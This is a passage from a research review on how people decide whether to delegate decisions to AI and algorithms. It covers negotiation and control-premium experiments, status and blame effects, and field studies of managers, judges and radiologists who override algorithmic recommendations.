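In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran a negotiation experiment that varied how much authority a language model had. Participants, 243 in all, traded colored chips in groups of three. In one game, an AI adviser proposed each move and the player could change it. In another, an AI coach commented on the move the player had drafted. In the third, an AI delegate made the move and the player could not veto it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and on any turn players could choose not to use the AI.

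When participants were asked which AI they would want in another game, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted no AI. Groups earned most with the delegate. Groups without AI in an earlier experiment had achieved 54% of the largest possible gain, and groups with the delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more. This advantage is uncertain because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The adviser and the coach made almost no difference to earnings. Zhu and colleagues think this is because players weakened the AI's proposals. Players changed 29% of the offers they had requested from the adviser, more often making the trade smaller than larger, and most ignored the coach's comments.

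The preference for an adviser fits the meta-analyses' finding that people respond less favorably to AI that acts. But this preference is weak evidence of a control premium, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately did not tell participants that the AI was better at the game. A player who doubts the AI's skill has a good practical reason to want to check its moves.

Players' choices also differed from what they said. They used the delegate for 49% of their offers, almost as often as they used the adviser (55%). This may be partly because each turn lasted only 60 seconds and the AI took about 10 seconds to respond, which left less time to consider its advice. A manager with two hundred files is under similar pressure. If her firm offered only a delegate, she might use it nearly as often as she would have used the adviser she preferred.

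### How long the premium could delay a handover

Suppose the manager delegates only when the program's decisions are worth 1.167 times her own, which corresponds to the 16.7% premium in Zurich. Suppose also that the two are equally good today and that the program's relative value grows by a fraction *g* each year. After *t* years the program's decisions are worth (1 + *g*)^*t* times hers, so she delegates after

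*t* = ln(1.167) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

At 5% a year, this is about 3.2 years. At 10%, it is 1.6 years. Other estimates of the premium give different delays.

| Estimate of the premium | Relative value at which people delegate | Delay at 5% a year | Delay at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues, expected payoffs | 1.071 | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
| Bartling and colleagues, certainty equivalents | 1.167 | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
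| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, corrected for overconfidence | 1.44 | 7.5 years | 3.8 years |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, uncorrected | 1.63 | 10.0 years | 5.1 years |

The estimates differ partly because they are percentages of different amounts. In Zurich, a principal earned at least 100 points before effort costs, even if the project failed. In the example above, she gave up 18 points to keep a decision worth 136, or 13% of the total. But deciding well added only 36 of those 136 points, so she gave up half of what the decision contributed. In the task with the shapes, a wrong choice earned nothing, so the premium is a percentage of the whole amount at stake. The larger figures are probably the better guide when "value" means what the decision itself contributes.

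The calculation also assumes that the manager can see how good the program is, that her own performance stays constant, and that her premium remains the same share of a decision's value. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Kotzian and colleagues found that people are slow to notice when an algorithm has the better record, which would lengthen the delay. If she loses skill while the program advises her, the program's advantage over her grows faster and the delay shrinks. Progress may also be uneven, and a new version that was 20% better would overcome a 16.7% premium on the day it arrived.

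The average premium also doesn't show how gradually a group of managers would delegate. In Zurich, premiums had a standard deviation of 15.6 percentage points. If premiums followed a bell curve with that spread and the program improved by 5% a year, about one in seven managers would delegate by the time the program equaled them. Half would delegate within 3.2 years of that point and five in six within 5.7 years, while the most reluctant 2% would take more than eight years.

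The history of clinical prediction offers a rough check on these numbers. The formulas that clearly beat the experts were right about 1.2 times as often (60% against 50%). That advantage should have outweighed a premium of 16.7%, yet most practitioners did not switch. Either their premium was closer to the larger estimates, or they had other reasons, such as disbelief in the formula or fear for their status.

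Another difference is that participants in these experiments paid for control out of their own earnings. When a manager overrules a good program, she enjoys making the decision, but her firm bears most of the cost of the worse hire. If she chooses whether to hand the decision to the program, she could therefore keep it much longer than one would expect from the table. If the firm chooses, how much she values control may hardly matter, unless she would leave or demand higher pay after losing the decision.

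On these estimates, the wish for control delays the handover of decisions to AI by years rather than generations, so it is not enough by itself to secure a lasting human veto. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for such a veto rests instead on firms' financial self-interest.

### Preferences that would block delegation at any accuracy

Some people might keep a decision however much they lost by doing so. Economists call such a preference *lexicographic*, because a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. A manager with this preference would compare accuracy only between options that left her equally in control, so she would never delegate to the program, however much it improved.

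This preference was rare in Zurich. A principal who had it would always have demanded the maximum effort of 100, and principals demanded that much in only about 2% of cases. However, they were deciding about small sums of money, and people might refuse to give up control on any terms when the decision is how to treat a sick child or whether to imprison someone. The survey by Kaiser and colleagues doesn't show whether they would, because someone who prefers a human judge may do so at any level of accuracy, or may change her mind if the algorithm makes a tenth fewer errors.

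A premium that grew as fast as the program improved would have the same effect. People might, for instance, value deciding for themselves more as it became rarer, but a session of two or three hours cannot show whether they would.

Even an ordinary premium can permanently prevent delegation, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If the manager is right about 90% of applicants, a perfect program is only 1.11 times as accurate as she is, so she will never delegate at a threshold of 1.167. The same is true of anyone who is right more than about 86% of the time, or more than 69% at a threshold of 1.44. The premium therefore protects human control most where people already decide well. A firm that also counts salaries may not face this limit, because a program can keep getting cheaper after it has stopped making mistakes.

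## Experiments on status, power, reputation and blame

A manager who lets a program make her hiring decisions may lose some of her colleagues' respect as well as the satisfaction of deciding. Her boss may question whether she is worth her salary, and she may still be blamed if the program chooses badly. The experiments on the control premium left out most of these social pressures, but other researchers have studied them directly. Some of the pressures make people hold on to decisions, while others make people give them up.

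### Top performers and the fear of losing rank

A good program could make an average recruiter nearly as effective as the best one in the office. The best recruiter would then have a reason to oppose it, even if it improved her own work. *More to Lose* (SimanTov-Nachlieli, 2024) tested this idea in five experiments that varied whether people saw themselves as better than their peers.

In one experiment, 209 business students guessed people's weights from photographs. Half then read that they had done very well compared with others, and half that they were average, whatever their real results. All learned that a powerful AI might become available to everyone in the next round. Of the supposed top performers, 24% said they did not want it, compared with 11% of the others. When they explained why, 27% mentioned a fear of losing their standing (one student wrote, "I don't want the bad ones to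 be good") and 23% mentioned confidence in their own ability.

Another experiment separated the effects of rank and skill. Each of 810 US employees read that 60% or 80% of their guesses were correct, and that this was either high or average compared with others. The AI was right about 90% of the time, so everyone could gain from it. A high rank lowered people's recommendation of the AI by 0.61 points on a nine-point scale, about twice as much as the 80% score did (0.30).

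The best evidence that fear of losing rank causes the opposition comes from an experiment in which 892 employees imagined they were programmers. Among those who read that the AI would change how people ranked, top performers supported it less than average performers did (5.48 against 5.82 on a seven-point scale). Among those who read that everyone would benefit equally and ranks would stay the same, top performers supported it more (5.91 against 5.62).

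These effects are small (roughly 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations), and even top performers were in favor of the AI on average. Top performers could still delay adoption, because firms often consult them about new tools and colleagues follow their lead. A firm could try to persuade them by promising that they will keep their rank, but it may be unable to keep that promise, since SimanTov-Nachlieli cites several studies in which language models helped weak performers more than strong ones.

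Experienced workers may resist for similar reasons. SimanTov-Nachlieli cites a 2022 paper by Allen and Choudhury among studies linking experts' confidence in their abilities to neglect of algorithmic aids. The paper's subtitle refers to "the countervailing forces of ability and aversion". If experience makes people better at using an algorithm but less willing to use it, the least experienced people will be the most willing to use it and the least able to notice its mistakes.

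### The status of people who work for an algorithm

People also expect to lose status, meaning the respect of others, if an algorithm manages them. In *Algorithmic management diminishes status*, Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) asked 229 full-time workers to rate the status of their jobs, then to rate it again as if an AI had replaced their boss. The average rating fell from 5.14 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale, or by 0.35 standard deviations. People seem to assume that an algorithm can manage only simple work, and therefore that anyone who works for one has a simple job. The effect persisted when the language model GPT-3 actually managed participants, giving them instructions, feedback and bonuses.

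Lower status does not necessarily make people refuse such jobs. Jago and colleagues offered to show about 200 people real advertisements for remote data work, and 51% asked for jobs with an algorithm as the manager. Some may have asked only out of curiosity, and the study took place during the pandemic, when many people were worried about finding work.

Workers may also tolerate worse treatment from an algorithm. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), human managers paid workers an average of 29 cents a round, while one of the AI managers paid 18 cents, about 38% less. The human managers rated 46% of workers as advanced, compared with 1% for that AI manager. As the title indicates, the workers did not become less motivated.

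The director who installs such a system loses no status, and the people who do seldom have a say in whether the firm adopts it. Their loss of status will therefore slow the handover of decisions to AI only if they quit, organize or become harder to recruit.

### Being seen to follow the AI

A manager who consults a program keeps her job title and her right to decide, but she may worry about how it looks if she nearly always agrees with it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) tested whether this worry changes how people work. Almog hired 450 freelancers on the online labor market Upwork to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories. After each answer, the worker saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. The workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

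A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and a higher score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their accuracy. The others knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and they were less accurate (76.4% versus 79.1%).

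The workers had been told that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI. To reassure some of them, Almog also said that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform, but this made no difference.

The workers apparently feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. Almog let workers choose whether their public feedback would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their judgment. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when workers expected the feedback to reveal how much they had used the AI.

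Their fear was justified. Almog later asked some of the workers to evaluate one another and paid them according to how accurate their eventual partner was. These evaluators still rated people lower for using the AI. Three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

Almog uses a simple model to show how such a penalty affects a sensible worker. She thinks her own answer is right with probability *p* and the AI's with probability *κ*. If only accuracy counts, she switches whenever *p* is below *κ*. If each switch also carries a penalty equal to a fraction *λ* of the penalty for a wrong answer, she switches only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*. With *κ* at 0.85 and *λ* at one third, as the evaluators' marks suggest, the threshold is about 0.52. She would therefore keep her own answer if she thought it was 60% likely to be right, even though she thought the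 AI's was 85% likely.

The Upwork workers who knew that others could see their reliance on the AI spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but neither those answers nor their decisions about when to switch were more accurate. So a firm that tracks how often its staff follow a program may slow the handover of decisions to it without getting better oversight.

People also use AI less when the only risk is embarrassment. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did the same task and then joined a short video call to hear whether they had won a bonus. Half of them knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. This half used the AI 10% less than the others and were 3.3% less accurate, although their pay depended only on accuracy and they would probably never meet the caller again.

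Almog cites similar evidence from other workplaces. Experiments by Reif and colleagues (2025) found penalties for workers who use AI, and in a study by Yang and colleagues (2025), physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. Managers may also give workers who use AI too little credit. In The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, a researcher named Riedl suggests that managers who learn only that someone used AI assume the AI led the work.

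A worker who always agrees with the program faces a more serious problem, because her employer may conclude that her job is unnecessary. In the economic model of *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), workers therefore override an algorithm even when their own information is worse than the algorithm's. This could backfire if the employer checks the results and finds, as in the study of teacher screening in Ghana, that the program does better alone.

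### Finding someone to blame

Taking advice can also protect a manager, because she can share the blame with her adviser if things go wrong. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch tested whether an AI adviser can offer this protection. They asked 143 experienced managers to forecast sales of walking aids with advice from either a marketing expert or an AI. Both advisers gave the same poor forecast. If a manager's final forecast was off by more than 10%, an imaginary management board would question her competence and make her write a justification.

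Some managers could avoid writing the justification by leaving the advice unchanged. When the adviser was human, this option cut the average adjustment from 5.05% to 2.76%, and the average forecast error rose from 17.0% to 18.4%. Managers thus accepted worse forecasts in exchange for protection from blame. When the adviser was an AI, the option did not reduce adjustments, which averaged 5.18% without it and 5.99% with it.

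The rule excused managers equally in both cases, but Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubt whether their superiors would hold an AI responsible. The evidence for this difference between advisers is weak, because the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059) and only 56 managers received the offer.

If the difference is real, it may shrink as AI improves. Among managers who could shift the blame to an AI, those who felt comfortable interacting with such systems adjusted its forecast by 4.48%, compared with 6.85% for the rest. Aschauer and colleagues treat this comfort as a sign that managers see the AI as socially competent. An AI that can explain its forecast to the board may be easier to blame than a formula that can't. But managers who are comfortable with AI may simply trust it more.

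People can follow an algorithm to avoid blame, even if nobody blames the algorithm itself. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) explains that a hiring manager can defend hiring a bad recruit more easily if the algorithm favored him than if she went against its advice and could be blamed for the mistake.

Suppose a manager loses 1 point if a recruit fails after the program recommended him, and 1.5 points if it did not recommend him. The program's candidate has a 70% chance of succeeding, so her expected loss from choosing him is 0.3. Her own favorite succeeds with probability *q*, so her expected loss from choosing him is 1.5(1 − *q*), which is smaller only if *q* is above 0.8. If she correctly judges that her favorite has a chance between 70% and 80%, she still does better for herself by choosing the program's candidate, and the firm misses the better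 recruit even though she has a formal veto and knows better than the program.

The same paper points out that blame is uneven. A manager risks little blame by turning down someone the program recommended, because any mistake stays hidden. She could therefore go on rejecting the program's choices long after she has stopped hiring people it rejected. Her veto would protect the firm from some bad recruits but would not help good applicants the program wrongly rejected.

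### Handing moral decisions to a machine

People seem to prefer an AI to a human delegate when they have only their own conscience to satisfy. In the experiments in *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), participants chose between two real donations, $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also leave the choice to a delegate and never learn the result. The delegate was an AI for some participants and another participant for others.

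In a sample of 800, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 7% to the other participant. In larger German and US samples, the figures were 28% and 18%. In every condition, most people kept the decision themselves, but they did not show the special aversion to AI in moral matters that studies of imagined dilemmas had led researchers to expect.

Real consequences made people more likely to delegate to the AI and less likely to delegate to a human. In the larger samples, 30% delegated to the AI when their choice could lead to a real donation and 26% when it was hypothetical, compared with 16% and 21% for the human delegate. Surveys that ask about hypothetical cases may therefore underestimate how willing people are to hand moral decisions to AI instead of another person.

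Aschauer and colleagues studied a different situation, which may explain why their results seem to contradict these. Their managers had to satisfy a board and had an expert as their human adviser, while the donors answered to nobody and could delegate only to an ordinary participant. AI may therefore relieve people's consciences before it becomes useful as an excuse. Hüholt and Szech also review studies with mixed findings on how outsiders react. In one, people punished decision-makers less for a bad outcome if they had delegated to a machine instead of a person. In another, people rewarded decision-makers less for delegating to a machine.

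Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions higher when the donation was real (2.81 on a five-point scale) than when the choice was hypothetical (2.63). Participants who could delegate to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjust their beliefs about AI to justify handing over responsibility. This is relevant to the version of the disempowerment argument in which people who profit from ceding decisions come to believe that ceding them is right. The effect is small (0.17 standard deviations), but it appeared within minutes and without any financial reward.

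Delegation may also help people do things they would not do themselves. Köbis and colleagues published experiments on dishonest delegation in 2025. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, from People Managing People, describes research of this kind led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which people were much less honest when they gave an AI a goal and let it choose the methods. A director could similarly tell a program to cut sick-leave costs and never ask whether it was screening out applicants with health problems.

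Hüholt and Szech cite research by Krügel and colleagues in which people did not correct a machine's decision when the decision benefited them. A director who gains from a program's misconduct likewise has little incentive to veto it.

### When departing from the program becomes the offense

The Upwork evaluators penalized people for following an AI, but managers can also penalize people for ignoring one. In a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, managers set bonuses for decision-makers who could follow an AI's recommendation or use their own judgment. According to ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, managers paid less to people who had departed from the AI's recommendation, even when doing so led to a better outcome. This press release gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the penalty was.

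The two results are compatible if managers want to know different things at different times. An employer choosing whom to hire wants to know how good a worker's own judgment is, and frequent switching looks like a bad sign. A boss reviewing one decision wants to know why the worker ignored the standard advice. An employee could face both pressures, and would then do best to follow the program whenever they might have to explain departing from it, and to seem as independent as possible the rest of the time.

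Which pressure is stronger probably depends on what colleagues do. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked people in the UK to imagine being new consultants who had to prepare a market analysis. In the scenario, they could get help from a senior analyst or an AI tool, and had seen which one their colleagues or boss usually chose. They then read which one they had used and that the client was unhappy with the work.

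Participants reported more regret if they had gone against the usual practice. They also regretted using AI more than asking the analyst, partly because they found a machine harder to blame. This difference in regret shrank when using AI was the norm. It made no significant difference whether the norm came from colleagues or the boss. Kornowicz and colleagues measured regret about an imagined choice, so their experiment doesn't show how people would choose. But they also describe a 2022 study by Bogard and Shu in which algorithm aversion reversed once using the algorithm was the norm.

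If this happens in firms, managers could hand decisions over to a program slowly at first and then suddenly. Suppose a manager gains 2 points from deciding better when she follows the program. She loses 10 points of reputation if she follows it when nobody else does, or departs from it when everybody else follows it. When a share *s* of her colleagues follow the program, she gets 2 − 10(1 − *s*) from following it and −10*s* from departing from it, so she does better to follow when *s* is above 0.4. Below that share, the practice dies out, and above it, everyone adopts it.

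The same pressure would make the change hard to reverse. Suppose 90% of managers follow the program, and then the job market changes and its advice becomes so poor that each of them loses 4 points by following it. The threshold rises to 70%, still below 90%, so no manager gains by being the first to stop. In this example, managers stop overriding bad advice, as gradual disempowerment predicts, but without having lost any skill. A boss could break the pattern by telling everyone at once to use their own judgment.

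### Whether people impose AI on others and resist it themselves

Power is control over resources and over what happens to other people. Powerful people might resist AI in their own decisions while imposing it on their subordinates. An ideal experiment would give some participants authority over others, then let those in charge choose whether an algorithm makes their own decisions, their subordinates' decisions or both.

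Few experiments test this directly. SimanTov-Nachlieli varied people's performance rank but gave nobody authority. Aschauer and colleagues studied only managers, so they could not compare them with people of lower rank. Ferreira and colleagues found that power over another person did not increase the control premium, but their participants had no lasting position to protect.

The closest test is a study by Freisinger and Schneider (2024), which Hüholt and Szech summarize. In an imagined decision about layoffs, people who decided on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to AI than people who decided for someone else, and people affected by the decision generally preferred a human. In interviews, people said they delegated mainly to be relieved of responsibility. This fits the hypothesis, although laying people off is unusually unpleasant, and managers may be less eager to give up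 decisions they enjoy.

Other findings contradict the idea that people generally resist AI in their own work. Average performers in SimanTov-Nachlieli's experiments welcomed AI, and Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that people preferred to delegate their decisions to an AI rather than to a person. When they could not shift the blame, the managers who forecast sales of walking aids changed the AI's advice about as much as the expert's.

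The evidence better supports a narrower hypothesis, that people give up decisions when any harm would fall on someone else or when the decision brings more blame than credit. They keep decisions that earn them respect. A manager might therefore let a program reject applicants but insist on choosing her own deputy.

Managers may also supervise AI less closely once it has a place in the hierarchy, so a firm that gives an AI a job title could weaken its own veto over the AI's decisions. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July 2026 paper by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group. They surveyed human resources and finance managers, ran a randomized experiment, and found that managers reviewed an AI's work less carefully when they thought of it as a coworker instead of software.

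### Which ranks would lose decisions first

If the person who orders a decision handed to AI usually loses little by it, decisions will tend to move to AI from the bottom of a firm upward. This is a prediction from the experiments, none of which followed a real hierarchy over time. The table applies it to hiring.

| Decision | Who can hand it to AI | What that person risks |
|---|---|---|
| Screening applications | The hiring manager | Little, since junior recruiters lose the status |
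| Choosing whom to hire | The director | Losing a manager who can take the blame |
| Setting hiring policy | The chief executive | Losing a director who can take the blame |
| Deciding the firm's strategy | The chief executive and the board | Their own status, control and reputation |

In the first three rows, the people who lose the decision can resist only by persuading their superiors, making the program fail or threatening to leave. The best performers are best placed to do this and have the most status to lose, so firms may automate the work of average staff well before that of their stars. At the top, the person who orders the handover is also the one who loses control, so reluctance to give it up could delay the handover longest there, although only a few people would still benefit from the delay.

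Organizations may keep middle managers in name so that there is someone to blame. A director who replaces a manager with a program can no longer hold the manager responsible for a bad hire. If superiors and courts are reluctant to blame an AI, he does better to keep the manager, have her sign off on the program's choices and discourage her from changing them. The program would then make most of the decisions, while she would have a formal veto and bear the risk of using it. Counting only the people with a right to overrule the program would miss this handover.

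Unpleasant decisions could be exceptions to this order. The layoff study suggests that a chief executive might let an AI choose whom to dismiss while junior staff still choose interviewees themselves. Senior people may also consult AI more than their subordinates realize. Almog's workers relied on it more when nobody could see, and a chief executive who drafts a strategy alone has fewer observers than a recruiter whose employer logs every click.

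## Field studies of managers and officials who override algorithms

Some employers log when their staff overrule a program, and researchers have obtained these records from retailers, hotels and other firms. The records cover months or years of real work by people with bosses and bonuses to consider. The number of overrides is hard to interpret on its own, because a manager who overrides often may have information the program lacks, or she may often be wrong. To tell which, researchers have to work out what would have happened if she had followed the program.

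### Hiring managers who went against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call-center work. The firms introduced an online test at different times in different places. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red score. Firms encouraged their hiring managers to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires. About 91,000 of these, made by 445 managers, came after the test was introduced.

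The test lengthened recruits' tenure by about 25%. This was valuable to the firms because half of the recruits who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

Managers still went against the test often. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which a manager hired the lower-scoring one and left the higher-scoring one unhired, then divided the total by the maximum possible. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. She has chosen the yellow applicant over five unhired greens, which makes five exceptions. Hiring two yellows over six greens would have made twelve, so her exception rate is 5/12, or 42%. The average rate was 22%.

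Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, her recruits' stays were about 6% shorter, even compared with those of recruits hired by managers at the same location with similar applicants. Testing also helped less where managers made more exceptions. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above the average.

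A manager might make many exceptions because her green applicants are weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. Managers also don't seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity, because exceptions did not noticeably improve output per hour at the firms that measured it.

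The main weakness is that the data show hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would seem to have overridden the test. But the result held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely.

Grove and Meehl suspected that a few excellent overrides could be hidden among many careless ones. In these data, the careless overrides did more harm than any excellent ones did good, though the excellent ones can't be identified. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit overrides, especially by the managers who override most often, or give managers more feedback about their recruits. They don't report whether any of the 15 firms did either.

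### Experiments that blocked overrides

A firm can measure the value of overrides more directly by blocking some of them at random. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, report an experiment by a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products.

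A likely explanation is that a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know why customers want it. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, describes a similar pattern. Managers improved the forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but could make them worse when people with an interest in the result pressured them.

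The largest experiments took place at Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers. Its algorithm sets discounts by default, and category managers can replace them with larger ones. They do this for about 7% of daily prices, which account for about 15% of revenue. A second group of managers approves the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, and checks only whether the overall level of discounts is acceptable.

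Category managers follow fashion trends that a pricing algorithm may miss. But they set one discount for all countries, while the algorithm can set a different one for each. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested whether the managers' knowledge of trends made up for this lost precision. Their first experiment, on 32,000 products in 12 countries, blocked only the overrides that the company's tools predicted would do badly, and this raised profits.

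The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of quality. This reduced revenue but had no significant effect on profits. Overrides that the tools predicted would do well did increase profits. Zalando could therefore gain by blocking bad overrides, but not by abolishing overrides altogether.

Huelden and colleagues, three of whom worked at Zalando, suggest that the company use its software to predict which of its managers' decisions are mistakes, and then block those decisions. Managers would keep their influence only where the software predicted they were right, so they would lose it where they disagreed with the software most strongly, including the rare cases in which the software was wrong.

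### When doing nothing is an override

Hotel managers override a pricing algorithm mostly by not acting on its recommendations. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine European hotels that paid an outside company for price recommendations. The data cover about 14 months and nearly 6 million combinations of room, arrival date and day. The recommendation for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every five weeks.

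When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time in the main sample, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by at least 10%. But actual and recommended prices often differed on a given day, so looking only at the changes would give the false impression that managers almost always obeyed. The hotels were at the fifth level of Sheridan's scale. At the sixth, where recommendations go ahead unless someone objects, the same busy managers would have followed nearly all of them.

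The managers' slowness also seems to have made the advice worse. Garcia and colleagues fitted an economic model in which a manager needs time to look at a recommendation and more time to work out a better price. In the model, the company that designs the algorithm wants her to act sooner, so it exaggerates the price changes it recommends. They estimate that it would recommend a rise of about €12 if its information justified €10. Managers seem to have allowed for this, since those who set a price by hand moved it by only about 0.7% for each 1% change in the recommendation.

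Garcia and colleagues then used the model to estimate what would happen if the hotels let the algorithm set prices by itself. Their baseline was the losses a hotel would suffer from wrong prices if it never changed them. The existing arrangement avoided only 1% to 3% of those losses, while full delegation would avoid 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the gain would come from changing prices more often.

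According to the model, the managers could have had more information than the algorithm. At the hotel with the most to gain, the algorithm's information explained about 36% of the variation in the best price. The manager could in principle have discovered the rest, but she rarely had the time. An algorithm with limited information can outperform a person who could learn more but seldom does, because it uses the information it has every day.

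These gains are simulated, and no hotel in the study tried full delegation. The hotels were small and family-run, so the person who would lose control of prices was often close to the person who could hand that control to the algorithm. Garcia and colleagues don't know why the hotels kept control, but suggest that managers may expect the algorithm to be biased or to make expensive mistakes. The company that sells the recommendations also has a reason to leave the final decision to the hotel, since doing so largely frees the company from liability for bad advice. Some firms in the industry offer a compromise, in which the algorithm can change prices within an agreed range but needs approval to go outside it.

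### Overrides that serve the user's own aims

People may also override good advice because following it is more work. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* reports a field experiment at a company that operates drinks machines in and around Tokyo. An algorithm recommended which products to put in each machine, and in simulations it increased revenue. The workers had an incentive to increase sales but were reluctant to follow the recommendations. The main reason they gave was the extra work, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022).

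Workers became more willing to follow the algorithm once it took their own sales forecasts into account. This resembles the laboratory finding that people accept a model more readily if they can adjust it slightly. The result also suggests that a firm could reduce overrides by asking its staff for information instead of giving them a decision.

Public officials may have aims that the algorithm leaves out. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) studied a pilot in a city inspections department. Both algorithms in the pilot predicted where inspectors would find violations much better than the existing method did. But the department's decisions did not improve, because inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to serve the organization's other goals. Kim and colleagues also interviewed 55 departments, all of which left inspectors considerable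 authority.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user's objective differs from the algorithm's in both cases. But the vending machine company would gain by overruling a worker who wants to avoid carrying crates, while a city might lose by overruling an inspector who wants to keep her travel time down or respond to complaints. The override rate doesn't distinguish the two cases, and neither does a measure of the losses from overriding unless it counts everything the organization cares about.

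### Judges and doctors

Bail decisions are harder to evaluate than prices because researchers see outcomes only for the defendants a judge releases. If a judge overrides an algorithm and detains a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used the roughly random assignment of cases to judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, of whom the algorithm rates 50 as low-risk. She releases 40 of the low-risk defendants and 10 high-risk ones, and 7 of those 50 fail, meaning they miss court or break the law. An algorithm that released the same number would have chosen all 50 low-risk defendants, including 10 whose behavior is unknown because she detained them. But a lenient colleague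 with similar defendants releases almost everyone who is low-risk, and 10% of them fail. The algorithm's choices would therefore have led to about 5 failures instead of 7, so her overrides led to more failures.

Even lenient judges detain some people, so Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the differences between judges to estimate what would happen if everyone with a given score went free. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. These judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to striking details of a case.

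This is the best evidence that a minority of judges do make the excellent overrides Grove and Meehl imagined. Abolishing overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best. A court system could instead let only the best judges override, but it would first have to identify them, and a judge's right to decide does not normally depend on a test of accuracy.

Judges may also override an algorithm because they want a sentence to do more than prevent crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the scores rated them as higher risk, but judges often treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores changed who went to prison without noticeably reducing either imprisonment or reoffending. Whether the judges' overrides were mistakes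 depends on whether sentencing should only prevent crime or also give young people a second chance.

In medicine, people can lose the benefit of an accurate algorithm without intending to overrule it. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists AI predictions that were more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average their diagnoses did not improve. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and treated its opinion and their own as independent although both drew on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that giving a case to either the AI or a radiologist would usually be better than having them work together. The study of teacher screening in Ghana by Awuah and colleagues suggests the same.

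### Override rates over several years

Showing whether people are handing over more decisions takes override rates from more than one point in time. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) uses a rare series of this kind from the fashion retailer Zara, covering seven clearance sales between the winters of 2010 and 2013. It studies how the managers responsible for each country's prices treated an algorithm's recommendations.

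Zara tested the algorithm in two countries in 2008, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8%. The company then introduced it country by country. Managers' pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without being told to. In the winter of 2010, managers departed from the recommendations 39% of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops and 54% of the time in countries where franchise partners ran them.

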